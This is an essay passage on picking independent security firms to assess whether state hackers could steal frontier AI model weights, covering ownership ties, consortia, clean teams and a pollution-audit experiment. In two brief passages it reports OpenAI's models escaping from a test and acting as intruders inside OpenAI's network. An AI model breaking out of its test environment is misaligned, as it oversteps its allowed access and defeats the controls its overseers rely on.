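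In practice, developers also have fewer firms to choose from than the count suggests. WithSecure sold its consulting business in 2025, so the people who understand a particular case may no longer work there. Five of the six central firms are based outside the United States, and a developer with American government contracts may be unable to give foreign investigators all the access they need. For such a developer, Volexity comes closest to being a ready-made independent American candidate.

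### When investigators leave and start again

Counting companies could understate the available expertise, because it belongs to individual investigators, who often leave large firms to found new ones. A merger may encourage them to do so. George Kurtz and Dmitri Alperovitch, for example, both worked at the antivirus company McAfee before they helped found CrowdStrike in 2011. On this view, new firms replace those that are acquired, and a buyer should look for experienced individuals instead of established names.

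But much of the money for new firms now comes from investors with stakes in AI. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, sold his first company to FireEye and his second to Google. After leaving Google, he founded Armadin, which uses AI to simulate attacks. In 2026, within two years of his departure, Armadin's investors included GV, an Alphabet venture fund, and Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. Armadin would fail the equity screen because Alphabet, an AI developer, holds shares in it.

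The other difficulty for new firms is getting telemetry. An investigator who leaves CrowdStrike or Microsoft still remembers cases and has a sense of how particular groups behave, but loses the right to search the records of what happened on millions of customers' computers. New firms can buy some of this data, but two of the obvious suppliers are no longer independent. Google owns VirusTotal, the file-scanning service, and Mastercard owns Recorded Future. A founder who left Google to avoid the ownership tie might therefore still have to buy data from it.

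Broad telemetry is very valuable to a developer that wants to know whether a state actor is already in its network. To find out whether a state could get in and copy the weights, the developer has more need of people who know from experience how such attackers work and have time to examine the defences. A new firm can do this by installing its own monitoring software and studying the client's logs. But its knowledge of other victims will become outdated, and within a few years it will need either a steady flow of new cases or access to somebody else's data.

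### Experience of AI data centres

Incident-response firms have gained their state-actor experience mostly on office networks, email systems and ordinary servers. But the machines that hold a frontier model's weights contain thousands of specialised chips with their own memory, very fast connections, and software that few companies outside the industry run.

The British Enhanced Level standard indicates what governments expect from a top incident-response firm, and little of it is specific to AI developers' machines. A firm must be able to collect logs from Microsoft 365 and Amazon's cloud, and to copy virtual machines from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The standard does not require either capability for Google's cloud, which Anthropic uses heavily. The firm must also have equipment that can intercept network connections of at least 10 gigabits per second.

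At that speed, copying a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or about a terabyte, would take a little over 13 minutes. Equipment that meets the minimum could therefore monitor a single connection that the weights might leave through. But servers in a large training cluster commonly exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, fast enough to copy the same file in 20 seconds. To see how an intruder reached the weights inside the cluster, a responder would need other equipment or have to rely on the developer's or cloud company's records.

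Memory forensics, Volexity's speciality, has a similar gap. The usual tools copy a computer's main memory but normally don't reach the memory of the AI chips, which holds most of a model's weights while the model is running. The method is still useful because an intruder's program would have to run on the ordinary processor at some point.

Of the central six, NCC Group has the closest known experience. It examined the design and some of the code of Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini on Google's own AI chips in sealed-off parts of Google's data centres. Since 2023 it has also been an approved reviewer in an industry programme that checks the built-in software of data-centre equipment. These reviews assess whether protections are sound, while Fox-IT's investigations show how state actors get around them. A developer that hires NCC Group should therefore ask for both its reviewers and Fox-IT's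 investigators.

SpecterOps, which tests OpenAI's production systems, may have more practical experience of a frontier developer's network than any of the six. But it is known for simulating attacks rather than investigating real ones, and it has its own tie to OpenAI. CrowdStrike has also carried out an investigation inside OpenAI, though the intruders were OpenAI's own models. The firms that know the most about AI developers' systems have generally learned it by working for them, so the firms with the most experience also tend to have commercial ties to the developers.

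## Setting up an assessment when no experienced firm is free of ties

A board committee that wants to know whether a government could steal its company's model weights will find about six experienced firms without a large tie to a frontier developer, and some of those have smaller ties. The White House accord doesn't help the committee choose, because the accord's reported terms don't define independence. The committee will probably need a tied firm for at least part of the work, so it has to decide what that firm may do.

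It is already fairly clear that the model weights at OpenAI and Anthropic are not safe from the most capable hackers. Security assessments have placed both companies at or below the third of five levels in a RAND framework, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not counter government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. A new assessor would have to establish how far each company's security falls short and what to fix first. A lenient assessor could understate the shortfall without claiming that the weights were safe.

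### Excluding firms that an AI company owns

The simplest rule bars any firm whose owner trains or hosts frontier models. It excludes Mandiant and the teams at Microsoft and Amazon, and outsiders can easily check whether a developer has followed it. Under this rule, no assessor's owner has a stake in the verdict or can learn a competitor's secrets through the assessors it employs.

This leaves the committee without Mandiant's case files and Microsoft's telemetry. That may be acceptable if the lead is one of the few untied firms that have recently investigated state hackers, but not if the developer ends up with an auditor who has never tracked such hackers through a network.

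The rule also does not restrict commercial ties. CrowdStrike would pass, although it is a partner in Anthropic's programme to defend power grids and water systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Accenture would pass too. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to promote Anthropic's Claude, days after announcing a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). By the time Anthropic chose it as an evaluator, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

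A firm's ownership can change during an engagement. Mandiant, for example, was independent at the start of March 2022 but belonged to Google by the end of September. The contract should therefore let the client replace the firm and recover its files if an AI company agrees to buy the firm.

### Separating threat intelligence from the verdict

A less drastic arrangement keeps the tied firm's knowledge but gives an untied lead control of the conclusions. The Bank of England's CBEST programme, which tests the defences of banks, has a similar division of labour. A threat-intelligence supplier describes the attackers a bank should expect, and testers then imitate them. For an AI developer, the work could run like this:

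1. The tied firm writes a threat report before it learns anything confidential about the developer. It describes which governments have attacked comparable targets, how they got in and what they did when a first attempt failed.
2. The lead turns the threat report into a set of attacks to simulate, adds its own and sets the scope.
3. The lead's staff test the defences and write the verdict. The tied firm answers questions but does not see the findings.
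4. The lead keeps the threat report and all later advice on file, so that a reviewer can compare them with the scope.

The tied firm never sees confidential information and has no say in how to word a close call. But its advice will be more general than advice from someone who has seen the network. An investigator who knows how a developer copies weights between data centres might remember a case in which attackers used a similar connection. Without that detail, the investigator might not think to mention the case.

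The arrangement fails if the tied firm leaves out something important. Suppose Mandiant wrote a threat report for an assessment of Anthropic and omitted attacks on data-centre technicians. The lead might then never test Google's data centres. A second threat report, from a firm with different ties, would make such a gap less likely. If it described attacks that Mandiant's report omitted, that would not prove Mandiant had hidden them, because two experienced firms normally see quite different attacks.

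A small lead auditor might also defer to a famous supplier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that a lead auditor could lend its name to work that a subcontractor really does. They suggested requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

### Forming a consortium

In a consortium, several firms examine the developer together and reach a joint verdict. Few firms can do the whole job alone, but a consultancy could supply staff and audit methods, an incident-response firm could supply knowledge of attackers, and a specialist could examine the AI chips. Members with opposing interests might also restrain each other. If Mandiant and Microsoft both examined OpenAI, Mandiant's staff would have reason to object if the findings were too lenient, and Microsoft's staff would have reason to object if they were exaggerated. But neither would have much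 reason to emphasize a weakness that all the large cloud companies share.

More people would learn where the weights are and how to reach them, and the firms would spend some time negotiating with each other. Brundage and colleagues also warned of diluted accountability. If a state later stole the weights, each member could blame another for missing the route. Firms that have to agree on every sentence will also tend to choose wording that none of them objects to, and that wording is rarely the clearest. The committee can reduce both problems by giving one firm the final say and publishing any dissent.

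Dividing the work between contracts can also leave gaps. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the evaluation of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic hired a different firm to test its network, each firm might assume the other was examining whether an intruder could use one of Anthropic's own AI agents to reach the model weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted the lead auditor to see the findings of any separate security assessment.

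### Asking a government team to judge the state attackers

A government team could partly correct the bias in commercial threat intelligence towards failed or clumsy attacks, because intelligence agencies know of operations that no company has detected. Mehta reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, argued that the developers would benefit from classified threat assessments. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments.

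The public would learn least from this arrangement, because the team could not publish the evidence behind its judgement. Foreign customers might not trust the judgement, since some of the agencies that know most about hacking also hack other countries. A government that relies on a developer's models for its own defence may also prefer not to embarrass the developer in public.

A government can also withdraw its experts, as the Trump administration did when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board, so an assessment should not depend entirely on officials.

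Giving the government team a narrow job is safer. It could brief members of the lead's staff who have security clearance, then comment on whether the simulated attacks resemble real ones. The published report would record whether the team had any objections it could not explain. For an American developer, this arrangement favours an American lead, which rules out most of the experienced firms without large ties.

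### Letting a third party choose and pay

None of these arrangements removes an assessor's wish to be hired again. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but said at the same time that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist, as Stanciuc reported. Brundage and colleagues listed other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry levy. They thought insurers deserved particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. They recommended no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

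#### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factory audits. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. The rules already looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

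The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
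- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same firm. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more honestly when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. This suggests that finding a reputable firm may not be enough to solve the problem.

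The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. They argued that the parts depend on one another. For instance, without repeat measurements a plant could still pay its auditor on the side, and without random assignment an auditor could still attract clients by being lenient.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report, describes how the project also roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A government team that finds a developer's weights exposed may likewise achieve little unless someone can require the developer to fix the problem.

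#### What changes when few firms can do the work

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted the new contracts than the researchers needed. A regulator choosing an assessor for an AI developer might have only three or four firms left after excluding those with ties to that developer. It could hardly drop one for poor work, so the threat of removal, which may have kept auditors honest in Gujarat, would be much weaker.

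Assessing a developer is also harder to repeat than measuring a chimney, which a second engineer can do ten days later. A second assessor would need the same access to secret information, and two honest assessors might still disagree about what a government could do. A second team could at least repeat some factual tests, such as checking whether a particular account can open the weights or whether copying them sets off an alarm.

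The most important difference is that the conflict here comes from an owner's shares, while Gujarat's auditors wanted more business from the plants. Central payment dealt with the auditors' conflict, but it would not change the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. A random draw could still assign Mandiant to Anthropic, so the regulator would have to remove tied firms before the draw. Only the repeat tests would help against both an owner's bias and an assessor's wish to be rehired.

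No such regulator or fund will be ready by 31 December. A board committee can copy parts of the system by paying the whole fee in advance for a fixed term, giving up the right to dismiss the assessor over its findings, and asking an outside body to pick from a shortlist. It can also set aside money to have another firm repeat a sample of the tests.

### Safeguards that miss an owner's stake

Brundage and colleagues proposed a longer list of protections for auditors' independence. They designed most of these for an individual with shares or a firm that needs the client's money, so the protections affect an owner such as Google much less.

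| Safeguard | Interest it limits | Effect on an owner's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer | An individual's own shares | None if only the parent company holds shares |
| Auditors disclose indirect conflicts | Shares held through funds or other companies | Readers learn of it, but it remains |
| People wait before moving between auditor and developer | Loyalty to a past or future employer | None |
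| No client provides too much of the firm's revenue | The need to be hired again | None |
| Firms keep audits apart from consulting | Other business with the developer | Little |
| Someone other than the developer pays | The need to be hired again | None |

The proposal counts shares in a company that owns part of the developer as an indirect interest. Under these rules, a Mandiant consultant with Alphabet shares has an indirect interest in Anthropic and could lead an assessment of Anthropic after disclosing that interest. The paper acknowledges that such edge cases need more detailed standards.

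The limit on revenue from one client can even favour tied firms. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues thought AI auditing might need a higher figure. A fee that is a tiny share of Google's revenue could put a small independent firm over the limit and force it to decline the job.

A committee can treat the shares and contracts of a firm's parent and sister companies as the firm's own. Accountants already follow a similar rule, since international ethics standards require every firm in an auditor's network to be independent of the client. Under such a rule, Mandiant could not lead an assessment of Anthropic, even if none of its consultants owned Anthropic shares.

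The list does allow experts with conflicts to take part. For example, someone who recently left a developer could join an audit of that developer as a subcontractor with a narrow technical job. A similar role suits a firm with ties to the developer.

### Protecting a rival's secrets

A tied firm that only writes a threat report does not need the developer's secrets. If its investigators also work on the assessment, the developer has to keep what they learn from reaching a competitor. Companies discussing a merger face a similar problem and often use a "clean team", whose members see the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

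The security firm should name everyone on the team and bar all other employees, including the team's usual managers, from the files. The developer can check this by comparing the list with a log of who opened each file. The developer should also ask who decides the team members' pay and promotion, because a manager at Google Cloud could learn a lot by talking to them without opening a file.

The team should work in the developer's offices, on computers the developer supplies and monitors. Mandiant would bring in a copy of its threat data instead of sending the developer's data to Google. The developer can search its logs for attempts to copy files and keep private phones out of the room. It can't control what the team remembers, and the copied threat data will gradually go out of date.

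Security firms normally add what they learn from each client to a shared threat database, so the contract must forbid adding findings about the developer's defences. If the team discovers a real intruder, however, other potential victims will want the malware and server addresses, so the contract should let the developer release those individually. To test compliance, the developer could plant a few invented server names in its documents and have an outside reviewer search the firm's database for them. Brundage and colleagues suggested similar markers to reveal whether a developer has trained a model on an auditor's test questions. Such markers can detect copied text but would miss a summary in someone's own words.

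Team members should also stay out of the owner's AI business for a period, perhaps two years. Cooling-off rules between an auditor and its client would not stop an investigator from examining OpenAI and then moving within Google to work on Gemini. Because Google employs both groups, it has to promise to keep them apart and provide a signed yearly statement of where each member works. The developer can compare the statement with public professional profiles. The ban may be hard to enforce against someone who resigns, because California law voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job.

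Independent firms need similar limits when they work for several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three developers involved the same testing company, Irregular. An assessor that every developer trusted would be an attractive target for a state, because one break-in could reveal the weaknesses of them all.

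### Three developers and four candidates

The table gives the largest role each candidate could reasonably have. A "witness" explains its own company's systems to the lead but has no part in the verdict.

| Candidate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Witness, because Google owns about 13% and hosts its models | Threat report, plus a few investigators if OpenAI agrees | Witness, because Alphabet owns both |
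| Microsoft | Threat report, and witness for Azure | Witness, because it owns about 25%, hosts models and helps defend them | Threat report |
| CrowdStrike | Search for intruders already in the network | Witness to its investigation in July | Search for intruders, if Google's own tools are not enough |
| Small independent firm | Lead | Lead | Lead |

#### Anthropic

A small American firm such as Volexity could lead the assessment and write the verdict. Microsoft is a better source for Anthropic's threat report than Mandiant, which Google owns, because Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is probably less than a tenth of Google's. Anthropic would not have to show Microsoft anything confidential. CrowdStrike's telemetry makes it well suited to looking for an intruder already inside the network. But CrowdStrike depends on access to Anthropic's models, so the lead firm should repeat some of CrowdStrike's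 searches before accepting that the network is clean.

The data centres are the weak point, because a small firm cannot inspect all the equipment that Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent to Anthropic and will rely heavily on what those companies' employees tell it. It could put the same written questions to all three and ask for demonstrations, such as having a technician try to open a dummy file of weights while the lead watches. Anthropic might also become the firm's largest client by far.

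#### OpenAI

Microsoft has too many interests in OpenAI to judge it, but the assessment lead needs Microsoft's evidence because Microsoft may hold copies of OpenAI's model weights. CrowdStrike can explain what it found after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July, but it should not judge how well OpenAI followed its advice.

Mandiant is more useful at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because the main risk is to OpenAI's own secrets and OpenAI can choose to accept that risk. A small independent firm would lead the assessment, with a few Mandiant investigators working under it in OpenAI's offices. Any praise from those investigators would be more credible because they work for a rival.

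OpenAI will be tempted, though, to withhold its network plans from Mandiant's staff because they work for Google. They would also be poor judges of Azure, which competes with Google Cloud. The small firm would therefore have to assess Azure largely by itself, and that may be the hardest part of the job. If OpenAI refused to admit Mandiant at all, Mandiant could contribute only its threat report.

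#### Google DeepMind

The lead should interview Mandiant's investigators, who may know Google's defences very well, but treat their answers as Google's own account. Microsoft could write the threat report, since it has no known stake in Google and the report would not require inside access to Google. CrowdStrike would add less, partly because it already supplies software to Mandiant.

NCC Group would be a natural lead, but it would have to declare its paid review of Google's Private AI Compute.

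Nearly all the evidence would come from Google, and the lead would have no outside cloud partner's records to check it against. A government team could help most in this case, because it might know of an intrusion that Google had missed. Google could also end the lead firm's independence by buying the firm, as it did with Mandiant.

If each of the three developers had a different lead firm, the assessments could use up NCC Group, NVISO and Volexity, the only firms that met the strictest test of independence. No such firm would then be left to assess Meta or SpaceX, or to repeat a sample of the tests. If one firm led all three assessments, it would learn the secrets of three competitors and might make the same mistake at each.

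### Reading the finished report

Outsiders will usually see only a summary of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues proposed that the developer publish this summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the developer chose only the favourable parts.

The list of ties should cover the assessor, its parent and every subcontractor. It should include shares, cloud contracts, side letters and access to restricted models, with a date for each, because a bare assurance that there were no conflicts is worth very little. It should also name anyone who stood aside and give the reason, which the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft did not do. Desai recommended that assessors disclose commercial relationships before the work begins and document how they manage conflicts.

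Readers should look under scope for a description of the attacker. A finding that the defences withstood "advanced threats" could mean two weeks of attempts over the internet, or six months in which the testers could also recruit employees and enter buildings. If the threat report described attacks that the lead never tried, the lead should explain why.

The exclusions can be more informative than the findings, so readers need to know whether the assessor left something out because it was irrelevant, because time ran out or because the developer refused access. Brundage and colleagues argued that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. A report that mentions such a refusal but still gives a clean verdict deserves suspicion.

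The assessor should also tell readers who saw the drafts, what changes they requested and whether anyone could delay or block publication. It is normal for a developer to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. The record should include the developer's objections and the assessor's replies. Readers can't assume they will be given any of this information because, as Anthropic acknowledged, there are no standards yet for how evaluators who work inside a developer should report.

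Finally, the report should identify which of the cloud partner's systems the assessor examined and where the assessor relied on certificates or the partner's own statements. OpenAI has proposed that governments require companies that host models, as well as those that develop them, to secure the systems they control. An assessor that looked only at the developer's own offices and accounts has no basis for concluding that weights in a rented data centre are safe from theft by a state.
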